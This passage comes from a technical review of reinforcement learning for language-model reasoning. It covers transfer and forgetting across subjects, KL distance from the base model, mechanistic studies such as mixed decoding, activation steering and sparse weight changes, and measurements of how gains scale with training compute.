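Some of these losses occur because the model doesn't stop at the right point. In one ToolUse problem, the task was to get five facts about axolotls. The base model wrote a single correct request. After mathematics training, the model wrote the same request, but then added a request for the program's output, made up more of the exchange and repeated its requests, so the test marked it wrong. Other losses are reasoning errors. In one HaluEval question, the trained model accepted a claim that *First for Women* was founded before *Arthur's Magazine*, although the prompt dated *Arthur's Magazine* to 1844–1846.

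The drops in score after fine-tuning probably overstate how much the models forgot. Both fine-tuned models scored exactly 0% on HaluEval, where guessing yes or no at random would get about half right, so they can't have been giving readable answers. The safety tests and ToolUse also cut responses off after 4,096 tokens, and a model that had learned to write long chains of thought could easily exceed that limit. A model that never reaches its answer is still worse for the user, but its knowledge may be intact.

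Training on harder problems in one subject can lower scores in another. Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with and without the easier ones. Removing them raised the AIME 2024 score from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered the HumanEval score from 82.3% to 73.1%, or by about 15 programming problems. HumanEval accuracy dropped sharply only after about 100 steps, so a shorter run would not have shown the decline.

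Training on a very narrow task can destroy the opposite skill. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to find counterexamples to false theorems in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026). Before training, the model recognized 27% of a set of true theorems as true. After supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 counterexamples, it recognized none of those theorems as true and invented counterexamples instead.

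Further training with GRPO raised the figure to 65% when the model earned a reward only for examples that made the theorem's conclusion false. The figure reached only 34% when the model also got partial credit for meeting some of a theorem's conditions and lost points for giving up. Zouak and colleagues attribute the gap to the partial credit. Every theorem in the training data was false, so the model was never rewarded under either scheme for recognizing a true one. The fine-tuning collapse recurred in all four of their training runs and in a Gemma model.

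### Familiar subjects and shared strategies

Both teams that varied the training subject explain uneven transfer by pretraining. Qwen's developers pretrained it on a lot of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning might bring those abilities out. Logic puzzles are rarer in pretraining text, so the model would have to learn more about them during reinforcement learning. As support, Cheng, Hao and colleagues cite their finding that training greatly increased coverage of Zebra puzzles, while on AIME the 7-billion-parameter base model caught up with the trained model after 64 attempts.

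This account is plausible, and experiments by Zhang, Neubig and Yue on artificial word problems support it, because transfer to a new setting required some exposure to it in pretraining. But nobody outside Alibaba knows how much logic Qwen's pretraining data contained. Both teams infer which subjects were familiar partly from how easily the model improved on them, which makes the argument somewhat circular. Familiarity is also hard to separate from difficulty. Some of the logic and simulation tests were among the hardest for the base model, and scores on hard mathematics tests also rose little after training on other subjects.

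Pretraining familiarity alone also explains little about losses. The strategy theory of Cheng and colleagues can account for both gains and losses, since training can favor a strategy that suits one new problem and suppress the one that another needs. It can also explain how the same data could move Qwen and Gemma in opposite directions, because the two models start with different strategy preferences. However, nobody measured those preferences, or the overlap between tasks, before training. Until someone uses such measurements to predict which scores will fall, the theory can fit almost any pattern of gains and losses.

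### Learning how to answer

A model can also gain on an unfamiliar test by learning habits that help on any test, such as finishing its answer and giving it in the required format. The starting scores suggest that this effect is large. Yang and colleagues' model began at 8–11% on GPQA, a science test on which guessing would give 25%. Mathematics training raised its score by nine points to 19.6%, which is still below chance.

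Their mathematics results have a similar problem. Qwen3-4B-Base began at about 40% on MATH-500, but Yin and colleagues had measured the same base model at 71.6%. In the scores logged during training, the model trained on mathematics ended at 66.3%, still below that figure. Yang and colleagues reported 82.8% for mathematics-only training in a separate evaluation, so the test conditions alone can change a score by more than 15 points.

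The clearest case is planning, where Huan and colleagues measured Qwen3-14B-Base at 10.7% on ACPBench and Cheng and colleagues measured it at 54.3%. After mathematics training, the two teams' scores were almost identical, at 65.4% and 66.1%. Training therefore appeared to add 55 points in the first trial and 12 in the second, and most of that difference must come from how each team prompted the base model or read its answers.

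Learning the format doesn't explain all of the gains. The two teams' starting scores agreed within half a point on LiveCodeBench and GPQA, where mathematics training added 6–11 and 5–15 points, respectively. The programming gain is the best evidence of real transfer in these trials, since a program has to pass its tests. Cheng, Hao and colleagues also continued each run until its scores leveled off, well after a model would usually have learned the format. They found the same pattern with a 32-billion-parameter model that followed instructions better from the start.

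None of the transfer trials trained a copy of the model on format alone, as *Spurious Rewards* did by rewarding any boxed answer. Without this simple control, we can't tell how much of each gain would remain after subtracting the effect of format.

### A short distance from the starting model

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue in *RL's Razor* that reinforcement learning usually causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning because it reaches a good policy close to the starting model, while fine-tuning may pull the model toward a distant one.

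Suppose a model sees a picture of an 8 and must name any even digit. It currently answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 20% and "3" 20%. A policy $q$ that gives only correct answers has a KL divergence from the starting model $p$ of

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^{+}) + \log\frac{1}{P},$$

where $P$ is the starting success rate and $p^{+}$ is the starting model restricted to its correct answers. The second term is the same for every such policy, so the closest is $p^{+}$ itself. It answers "4" 75% of the time and "8" 25%, at a divergence of $\log(1/0.8) \approx 0.22$. If the training examples always say "8", fine-tuning ends at a policy that is just as accurate but has a divergence of $\log(1/0.2) \approx 1.61$. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under suitable conditions, training on the model's own attempts with a 0-or-1 reward leads to the closest policy, even without a KL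 penalty.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry and tool-use problems, and measured forgetting on six unrelated benchmarks, including IFEval and HumanEval. At the same accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning caused much less forgetting. A poorly chosen learning rate can't explain this result, because they trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs between accuracy and forgetting that each method could achieve.

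KL divergence on the new task predicted how much a model forgot. A curve fitted to it explained 96% of the variation in a small image network, which learned a digit task like the one above, and 71% in the language models. (These figures use KL measured from the starting model to the trained one, the reverse of the direction in the proof. In the image network, the direction used in the proof explained 93%.)

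Two further experiments make distance from the starting model a more convincing cause of forgetting than the algorithm. When the researchers fine-tuned the image network on the correct labels closest to its starting answers, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. On the chemistry task, they compared four methods that differed in whether they used the model's own attempts and whether they learned from wrong answers. Using the model's own attempts reduced forgetting, but learning from wrong answers did not. Huan and colleagues' runs also fit this pattern. On IFEval prompts, their reinforcement learning model had a KL divergence of 0.019 from the base model, compared with 0.283 for one of their fine-tuned models.

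A small distance explains why losses are usually moderate, but not which tasks the model will get worse at. It is one number for the whole training run, and Cheng and colleagues' Qwen improved at planning and got worse at tool use in the same run. Shenfeld and colleagues also say they don't know why a larger shift on the new task damages old skills.

### Larger models and longer runs

The largest model in any of these controlled trials had 32 billion parameters, and most had 14 billion or fewer. Yang and colleagues used a single 4-billion-parameter model, and Shenfeld and colleagues tested language models only at 3 billion. A larger model might have more abilities shared across subjects for training to draw on, or it might start with so few formatting errors that much of the apparent transfer disappears. Nearly all the evidence comes from Qwen models. The same mathematics training moved many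 scores in opposite directions in Qwen and Gemma models, but scores on true theorems collapsed after fine-tuning in both.

The runs were also short. Huan and colleagues stopped after 140 steps, and Cheng and colleagues' main transfer results come from step 200, while R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 steps. Forgetting could grow over a longer run as the policy moves further from its starting point, and the late drop on HumanEval suggests that the growth may not be smooth. However, large developers train on many subjects at once, which reduced interference in both trials that tested this.

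All of these trials used answer checks or other automatic tests as the reward. Apart from the chat training by Yin and colleagues, which raised mathematics scores, there is little controlled evidence on whether a reward model would produce wider transfer or smaller losses. Adding a reward-model run to the six-subject trial would test this directly. IFEval and the safety tests would be the most informative measures, because preference training is meant to protect instruction following and safety.

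## Studies of what changes inside the trained model

Benchmark scores show how much a model improved, but not which changes in the model caused the improvement. Researchers have looked for those changes in the trained model's token choices, strategies, activations and weights. Some of the best evidence comes from making a base model behave more like its trained version and measuring how much of the gain this reproduces.

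In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026; not the team that pretrained models on artificial word problems) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO and an answer check, then tested it on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025, with 16 attempts at each. Training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. The trained model also consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem", wrote twice as much, and used the word "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 before training.

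Any of these habits might have caused the gain or might be a side effect. Comparing the two models can't show which, because all the habits changed together. Zhang and colleagues therefore intervened on the base model while it was writing, testing one possible cause at a time.

### Favoring responses the base model finds likely

Their first test used power sampling, a method from Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*. It raises the base model's probability of each complete response to a power $\alpha$ and rescales:

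$$p_\alpha(y \mid x) = \frac{p(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y'} p(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

Both teams used $\alpha = 4$, which makes a response that was twice as likely as another 16 times as likely.

Lowering the sampling temperature also favors likely text, but it acts on one token at a time. Suppose first step A leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, while first step B leads to two solutions with probabilities of 30% each. Ordinary sampling picks B 60% of the time. A temperature of 1/4 raises the probabilities of the two first steps to the fourth power, so B is picked 84% of the time. Power sampling instead raises the probabilities of the complete solutions to the fourth power, and A is picked 61% of the time.

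The formula for ideal training gives the same distribution as power sampling if the reward is the logarithm of the base model's own probability, with $\alpha = 1 + 1/\beta$. Power sampling is therefore equivalent to ideal training that rewards likelihood instead of correctness.

No computer can add up the probabilities of all possible responses, so Karan and Du approximate the result. Their program writes a block of text, picks a random earlier point and rewrites everything after it. It then keeps either the old or the new version, using a rule that favors the likelier one. After ten rewrites it moves on to the next block. This generates about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

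Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6% on MATH-500 with ordinary sampling, 69.0% with low-temperature sampling and 74.8% with power sampling, while a GRPO-trained version scored 78.5%. Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning without any training, although lowering the temperature alone produced most of its gain over ordinary sampling. Power sampling's largest lead over GRPO in Karan and Du's results was 60 points, on HumanEval with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. That lead means less than it seems, because GRPO had lowered the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

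Zhang and colleagues found a smaller benefit from power sampling. It raised Qwen3-4B-Base from 71.1% to 73.5% on MATH-500, while training raised it to 84.4%. Their ordinary sampling already used a temperature of 0.6, which left less room for improvement. On AIME 2024, power sampling scored 9.6%, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On AIME 2025, it scored 13.8% against 9.6%, but always taking the most likely token did about as well, at 13.3%. With the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, power sampling scored below ordinary sampling on both exams.

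A likely explanation is that favoring high-probability responses helps only when those responses tend to be right. Qwen3-4B-Base answers most MATH-500 problems correctly but only a tenth of AIME problems. If a correct solution is half as likely as a wrong one, power sampling makes it a sixteenth as likely. An answer check would reward the correct solution however rare, so the AIME result doesn't rule out sharpening in the broader sense used in the coverage dispute.

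The sampler also had trouble with long responses. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so a method that favors likely text may favor it too. Zhang and colleagues also raised the token limit from 3,072 to 8,192 but kept the original 16 blocks and ten rewrites per block. This made each block much longer, so ten rewrites may have been too few to approximate the intended distribution.

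### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

In the next test, the base and trained models read the same text at every step. If their most likely next tokens differed, the program used the trained model's choice. Otherwise it sampled from the base model. This mixed decoder took only about 4% of its tokens from the trained model but recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1 (95% interval 77% to 109%). On MATH-500, it recovered 87% to 107% of the gain for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

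| What wrote the response | AIME pass@1 | AIME pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, starting with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| The same, with the base model's top token wherever the two models disagreed | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Mixed decoder | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |
| Base model, with "Wait" inserted by a fixed rule | 4.5% | 20.8% |

The low rate of disagreement between the two models is more informative than the high recovery, which is less surprising than it looks. Where the models agree, they have the same top token, so if the program had always taken the top token in those places, it would have reproduced the trained model's most-likely-token output exactly.

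Four percent is still about 250 tokens per response, and nobody knows how many of them matter. Zhang and colleagues examined 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed 16 times, and found that three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording.

A few tokens can have a large effect because the model continues from whatever it has already written. Responses from the mixed decoder averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and nearly twice the base model's 3,248, although the base model wrote 96% of the tokens. The count of disagreements also doesn't measure how far the probabilities moved. A shift from 51% to 49% can change the top token and the rest of the solution, while a fall from 90% to 60% leaves the top token unchanged.

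### The opening word and the timing of doubt

Forcing the base model to start with "Alright" recovered 35% of the gain without further help from the trained model. The exact share is uncertain, since "Alright, I" recovered only about 17%, and the base model's score varied between 8.2% and 10.3% from run to run. Part of the benefit may come from format. In 43% of the mixed decoder's responses, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests that the base model was about to continue the chat template rather than start on the problem.

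Later choices contributed more than the opening did. With the same opening, the mixed decoder scored another 5.2 points higher. Using the base model's top token where the two models disagreed added only 1.5 points, so most of the 5.2-point gain came from the trained model's choice of tokens rather than from less random sampling.

One AIME problem asks how many pairs of integers from −100 to 100 satisfy $12x^2 - xy - 6y^2 = 0$. The equation factors into two cases, with 51 and 67 solutions. In one response, the mixed decoder added these to get 118. The base model would have started a new section next, but the trained model supplied the token "Wait". The base model then wrote most of the check for overlap that followed, found that (0, 0) belonged to both cases, and corrected the answer to 117. On its own, the base model had failed all 16 attempts at this problem.

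The trained model uses "Wait" more often than the base model and is more accurate, but forcing the base model to use the word more often lowered its accuracy. One rule replaced the section marker with "Wait" when the base model began a new section right after a formula, and pass@1 fell to 4.5%. Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the five most likely next tokens. All 282 responses with six or more of these insertions were wrong, although the trained model uses the word about that often.

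The base model's uncertainty is a good predictor of where training changes its choices. Given one token position where the base and trained models' probabilities differed greatly and one where they didn't, a predictor that used only the base model's confidence ranked the first higher about 97% of the time. But power sampling at the positions it flagged left pass@1 at only 9.8%.

### Accuracy without the same loss of variety

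The mixed decoder solved 67.5% of the AIME problems at least once in 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. Its lead over the trained model is probably real (95% interval: 0.8 to 11.0 points), but the interval for its lead over the base model just includes zero.

Zhang and colleagues also tried using a single model for each response, choosing the trained model 92% of the time. This matched the mixed decoder's pass@1 but solved only 61.5% of the problems in 256 attempts. Combining the models within a response therefore solved more problems than switching models between responses. Both methods had the same number of attempts but not the same compute, because the mixed decoder runs both models for every token.

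Some of the trained model's choices are evidently useful on problems that it rarely or never solves by itself, so counting only the problems it solves can understate what it learned. The result doesn't establish that training created new reasoning, because the mixed decoder differs from both original models.

### Choosing among strategies

The range of strategies a model uses can also narrow. In the sampling tests, Cheng and colleagues' Qwen model used fewer strategies per question after mathematics training, though some of them did not appear in the base model's attempts. The average fell on all six benchmarks, most in programming, with an overall drop of 0.58 strategies (95% interval 0.38 to 0.78).

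The language model that grouped the solutions had no information about which model had written them or whether their answers were correct. The count included wrong and unfinished solutions, so a lower count doesn't necessarily mean a loss of ability.

One programming question asked for the smallest difference between two numbers at least a given number of positions apart in a list. Of the base model's 16 responses, eight used binary search, six compared pairs with nested loops, and two sorted positions by value. All 16 of the trained model's responses used binary search, which is usually much faster than nested loops on a long list.

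Narrowing can also remove a working method. On a CodeContests problem that required summing differences among up to 100,000 numbers, the base model succeeded in 375 of 1,024 attempts, including one that sorted the numbers first. After training on mathematics and code, it failed all 1,024 attempts because its programs were too slow. On another problem, the same training raised successes from zero to 74.

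These counts show what changed but not how much each change contributed to accuracy. Cheng and colleagues could have tested that directly by making the base model use the trained model's preferred strategies, but they did not.

### Steering the base model's activations

In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) changed a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They sorted the sentences in trained models' reasoning into 5 to 15 categories according to their activations. For each category, they then found a vector that, when added to the base model's activations, made its next token more like the trained model's. Adding such a vector is called steering.

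The trained model processed the text as the base model generated it. Where their predictions differed, the trained model's activations determined which category to steer the base model toward, but the base model still generated the token itself.

Steering the base model on only about 5–12% of tokens recovered an average of 76% of the improvement that reinforcement learning gave four models on three mathematics tests. For distilled models, Venhoff and colleagues report an average recovery of 11%, but that figure appears to include QwQ-32B, which had both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The average for the four purely distilled models is 8.5%.

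In the clearest comparison, Venhoff and colleagues studied two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, one with reinforcement learning and one by distillation. Both scored 96–98% on MATH-500, but steering the base model recovered 60% of the gain from reinforcement learning and only 15% of the gain from distillation. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation teaches new ones.

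Control experiments support part of this conclusion by showing that both the direction and the choice of category mattered. Replacing the learned directions with random ones made the base model worse, and steering toward a random category recovered only 20–28% of the gain.

However, training may teach a model more than when to use skills it already has. Venhoff and colleagues fitted the directions to the trained model's own tokens, so steering may carry over some of what training taught besides timing. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models trained by reinforcement learning, steering also left 40–51% of the gain unrecovered on the two harder tests. That remainder could be new skill, or something that a handful of directions can't represent. The low recovery for distilled models could also reflect the limits of the method.

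### Parts that become active during training

*Thinking Sparks!* (Park, Jeong and Kang, 2025) tracked which attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another, became active during training. Under supervised fine-tuning, many heads became newly active on mathematics problems and stayed active. Under GRPO, fewer did, and their number rose and fell with the reward.

An attention head that becomes active during training may not contribute to the gain. When Park and colleagues switched off newly active heads in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, its AIME 2024 score fell from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of about one problem. Doing the same in a 7-billion-parameter model raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%.

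Even a large drop in scores can be hard to interpret. In the smaller model, switching off heads associated with trivia questions reduced every score to zero, including mathematics. The model needed those heads to work, but they aren't necessarily the source of its mathematical reasoning. Switching off a part tests whether the model needs it, while adding tokens or steering to the base model tests whether the addition is enough to produce the gain. Neither test shows that training produced the gain through the same mechanism.

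*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports that training on easy problems mainly strengthened activation patterns associated with direct answers and basic calculation, while training on problems of medium difficulty strengthened patterns associated with both calculation and multi-step reasoning. Medium problems also produced the largest gains, but this alone doesn't show that the activation changes caused the gains.

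### Sparse changes in the weights

Reinforcement learning also leaves most of a model's weights almost unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after training. Between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, depending on the model (86.0% for R1-Zero), compared with only 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning.

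Values count as "the same" here if they are within 0.00001 of each other. The number format used can store values near 0.01 only about 0.00006 apart, so smaller changes are lost to rounding when a developer saves the model. The learning rate affects how many changes are large enough to be kept. Fine-tuning often uses a much higher learning rate, as it did in the transfer trials, and this may explain some of the contrast between the two methods.

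The changed weights were spread across nearly all layers. Mukherjee and colleagues measured the rank of each matrix of changes, which is the number of independent directions needed to describe it. The ranks averaged more than 99% of the maximum, so a few directions could not summarize the changes.

After a full training run, they also started again and froze every weight that had not changed. In two experiments, the resulting model was nearly identical to the fully trained one and scored at least as well on every test. Changing the frozen weights was therefore unnecessary in those runs, but the researchers could identify which weights to freeze only after training the whole model once.

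Changing a small share of a model's weights can still change its abilities substantially. The 14 percent of R1-Zero's 671 billion weights that changed amounts to about 94 billion. The model also reuses its weights for every token, so a slight adjustment can alter many close decisions in a long solution. Sparse changes do not rule out new procedures either. Models trained on an artificial grammar learned shortcuts that were absent from their pretraining, and learning such a shortcut does not inherently require changing most of the weights.

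Weight updates seem to be sparse mainly because the model trains on text similar to what it already writes. Rejection fine-tuning, which trains the model on its own successful attempts, left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one experiment. Removing the KL penalty from a GRPO run made almost no difference to the sparsity.

Sparse updates also occur in training without answer checks. Direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model, left 81.4% of the weights unchanged in the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model and 95.2% in the 70-billion-parameter one. We therefore can't use the number of changed weights to judge whether a model learns more about reasoning from preferences or from verified answers.

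## Measurements of returns to more training compute

Most controlled trials stopped after a few hundred steps, so they can't show how much more the model would have improved with longer training. Several groups have measured how accuracy grows with the compute used for reinforcement learning, and some have tried to predict where the gains end.

A plateau can mean three things. The benchmark may have almost no unsolved problems left. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the model of that name scored 97.0% on AIME 2025, or about 29 of the 30 problems, so a better model could score only slightly higher. The training recipe may also have reached its limit, even though a different recipe would improve the same model further on the same problems. Or accuracy may still be rising, but the next gain would take too much compute.

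Performance can appear to reach a ceiling when further gains are possible but require too much compute. If every tenfold increase in compute adds 15 points, going from 1,000 to 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics processor) adds 15 points, but the next 9,000 GPU-hours add only about 4. The curve appears to flatten, but it is a straight line when compute is plotted on a logarithmic scale.

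### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on runs that mostly trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics with an answer check. Every 100 steps they measured pass@1 on 1,000 problems held out from the training set. The results followed an S-shaped curve:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

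$R_0$ is the accuracy at the start and $R_C$ the accuracy after compute $C$. $A$ is the ceiling, which the curve approaches but never reaches. $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

The fit for the final recipe, ScaleRL, gave $A = 61.0\%$, $B = 1.92$ and $C_{\text{mid}} = 2{,}542$ GPU-hours. In this fit, training with twice $C_{\text{mid}}$ yields $1/(1 + 0.5^{1.92}) \approx 79\%$ of the total gain.

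| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 2,542 | 50% |
| 5,084 | 79% |
| 8,000 | 90% |
| 16,000 | 97% |

Khatri and colleagues also fitted the curve to the first half of a 100,000-hour run, and the second half followed the prediction closely. This test was fairly easy to pass because, by their fit, the model had already made 93% of its total gain at 50,000 hours and would reach 98% at 100,000. The second half could add at most about 3 points, and the ceiling's margin of error, estimated from repeated runs, was 2 points. The result is still evidence against the power law used for pretraining, which gave a ceiling of 100% when they fitted it to the same data.

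### What raises the ceiling

The ceiling depended on the recipe and the model. The table gives some of the fitted values.

| Choice | Options | Fitted ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Precision of the output layer (in an earlier recipe) | Standard → 32-bit | 52% → 61% |
| Maximum response length | About 14,000 → 32,000 tokens | 61.0% → 64.5% |
| Batch size | 512 → 768 → 2,048 | 60.5% → 61.0% → 64.5% |
| Model | 8 billion parameters → the larger Llama 4 Scout | 61.0% → 71.0% |
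| Attempts per problem, same total | 8 → 16 → 24 → 32 | 58.5% → 61.0% → 59.0% → 59.5% |

Numerical precision matters because one program generates the responses and another trains on them. Rounding makes their token probabilities differ slightly, and the update depends on the ratio between the two. Changing the loss function, the formula that turns advantages into updates, also raised the ceiling. A method called CISPO limits the weight of tokens that GRPO's cap would exclude, so they still contribute to the update.

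Other choices mainly affected how quickly training approached its ceiling. Sending each updated model immediately to the processors that generate responses, instead of finishing a whole batch first, let training reach about the same ceiling with less compute. Different ways of scaling the advantages made little difference to the ceiling or the speed.

Whether a change affects the ceiling or only the speed can depend on the rest of the recipe, however. When Khatri and colleagues removed one improvement at a time from ScaleRL, the ceilings stayed within about 2 points of each other and the versions differed mainly in speed. The older loss function had lowered the ceiling in the earlier recipe, but going back to it in ScaleRL did not. Several of the improvements may prevent the same instability, so any one of them can be removed if the others remain.

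Developers who compare recipes only in short trials can choose the wrong one. The run with longer responses needed 4.4 times as much compute as the run with shorter responses to reach half of its total gain, but its ceiling was 3.5 points higher. In slides for a 2026 conference, Khatri and colleagues warn developers that they "cannot fix a low-ceiling recipe by training for longer".

Some runs got worse instead of leveling off. Accuracy typically fell once 10–15% of responses were hitting the token limit, and a standard GRPO recipe became unstable this way after about 6,000 GPU-hours. With small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stalled while accuracy kept rising on held-out problems similar to those in training. The fitted ceiling therefore applies to problems like the training ones and is weak evidence of how well the gains transfer.

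### Fits without a ceiling

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They modeled the failure rate $L$, which is one minus accuracy, for a model with $N$ parameters:

$$\log L = -k(N)\log C + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K_{\max}}{1 + N_0/N}.$$

Here $k$ measures how quickly failures fall as compute grows, and $E(N)$ sets the starting level. If $k$ were 0.1, ten times the compute would multiply the failure rate by $10^{-0.1} \approx 0.79$, reducing it from 50% to 40%, and another tenfold increase would reduce it to 32%.

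This formula has no ceiling below 100% accuracy, but the benefit of model size levels off because $k$ approaches $K_{\max}$ as models grow. Larger models learned faster, though the improvement slowed beyond 32 billion parameters. At small compute budgets, the 32-billion-parameter model outperformed the 72-billion-parameter one because it could take more training steps. Only one Qwen model was larger than 32 billion parameters, so the evidence for this leveling-off is limited.

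The formula also fitted Llama 3 models, and a fit to the smaller Qwen models predicted the largest one's results well. But Khatri and colleagues' failed power law shows that a good fit on the rising part of a curve doesn't rule out a ceiling. Tan and colleagues ordered their training problems from easy to hard, so their curve reflects harder problems as well as more compute.

In their experiments on repeated data, which held the total amount of training fixed, a 7-billion-parameter model did about as well when it saw each problem 25 times as when it saw each only once. It began to overfit at 100 repetitions. A shortage of new problems is therefore unlikely to cause an early plateau.

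Most other fits from 2026 are log-linear, so each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. This can't continue forever, since accuracy can't exceed 100%. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) derive the log-linear relationship as an approximation to the S-shaped curve before it flattens. They trained small models on chess games and then on chess puzzles, but only the runs with their 20-million-parameter model had enough data to estimate a ceiling.

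Cheng and colleagues tested the straight line and the S-shaped curve by fitting both to the first 200 steps of their two Qwen runs, then continuing the runs to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable at step 200. Afterward, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added coding problems leveled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. A straight line fitted to the first 200 steps therefore couldn't show which run would slow down. Forecasts were less reliable for coding and planning tests than for mathematics.

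In Shen and colleagues' experiments, chess models pretrained on more games gained more from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. For the smallest chess model, the share of total compute used for reinforcement learning that gave the best pass@1 rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. In the larger chess models, pass@16 stayed almost flat during reinforcement learning, and more pretraining often raised it further.

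Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a better result for a much larger model. Both pass@1 and pass@16 grew log-linearly on the training problems, and accuracy also rose on problems outside the training set. Meta concludes that training made the model more reliable without reducing the diversity of its reasoning. But 16 attempts are too few to establish that diversity was preserved, since the base models tested by Yue and colleagues often caught up with the trained models only after tens or hundreds of attempts.

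Microsoft AI also reports log-linear gains over thousands of steps, but it changed its recipe during training. It raised the maximum response length in stages from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, and it restarted the run several times by fine-tuning a base model, sometimes a newer one, on successful responses from earlier training. Khatri and colleagues found that longer responses raise the level at which performance plateaus, so Microsoft's log-linear trend may be a series of S-shaped curves, with the recipe changing before each one flattened.

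### Falling entropy as a possible cause

One explanation for the ceiling is that the model's outputs become less varied. Training tends to lower the entropy, or spread, of the model's next-token choices because it reinforces tokens that were often likely already. Researchers call a rapid fall in entropy "entropy collapse". As entropy falls, attempts at the same problem become more alike, so more groups give GRPO no signal.

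Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, fitted accuracy $R$ to entropy $H$ with

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b.$$

At zero entropy the formula gives a ceiling of $b - a$. If $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.7$, accuracy is 37% at an entropy of 0.5, 48% at 0.1 and 50% at zero. On this account, accuracy rises as the model's outputs become less varied, and the gains run out when almost no variety is left.

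Entropy and accuracy both change steadily during training, so a smooth curve relating them doesn't show that one limits the other. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had almost the same entropy at each step, yet the larger batch gave much better benchmark results throughout. If Cui's formula holds for both runs, its constants must differ between them, so the formula doesn't explain why their ceilings differ.

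Most attempts to prevent entropy collapse adjust GRPO's cap on how much an update can change a token's probability. DAPO allows larger increases than decreases, so that unlikely tokens can become more common. Khatri and colleagues found that loosening DAPO's upper limit raised the performance ceiling up to a point, then lowered it. This fits the experiments in *POPE*, where loosening the cap made responses increasingly random.

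Microsoft AI adjusts the limit automatically. After each step, its program loosens the limit if the model's entropy is below a target of 0.3 and tightens it if entropy is above the target. This worked better than adding a reward for entropy. Microsoft's long run continued for thousands of steps without entropy collapse, but so many other parts of the training recipe were new that we can't tell how much the entropy control contributed.

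### Ord's case that the gains will become too expensive

Even if no training recipe has a low performance limit, further gains may become too expensive to pursue. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (November 2025) makes this argument using two charts from OpenAI's announcement of o1. One plots AIME accuracy against training compute, and the other against inference compute, the computation a model uses to answer. Each chart covers about a 100-fold increase in compute.

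Over that range, more inference compute raised accuracy from about 20% to 80%, while more training compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. Each tenfold increase in training compute therefore added about half as much accuracy, so matching the gain from a 100-fold increase in inference compute takes about a 10,000-fold increase in training compute.

Ord's figure of 10,000 times the compute for a 60-point gain is rounded. A gain of 33 points over two tenfold increases in compute averages 16.5 points per tenfold increase. At that rate, a 60-point gain would take about 3.6 tenfold increases, or about 4,300 times the compute. Ord also used a later chart, in which accuracy rose from 26% to 88% as training compute grew 10,000-fold across o1 and o3. The same calculation for that chart gives about 7,400 times the compute.

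Such increases were feasible at first because reinforcement learning initially used little compute compared with pretraining. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of compute. Raising reinforcement learning from 1 unit to 10 increases the total by 9%, from 101 to 110. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 increases the total 5.5-fold, from 200 to 1,100. Ord cites a chart from the company xAI suggesting that its Grok 4 model already used as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. He expected perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability from scaling up training by another 10 or 100 times, and then an end to gains that require relatively little compute.

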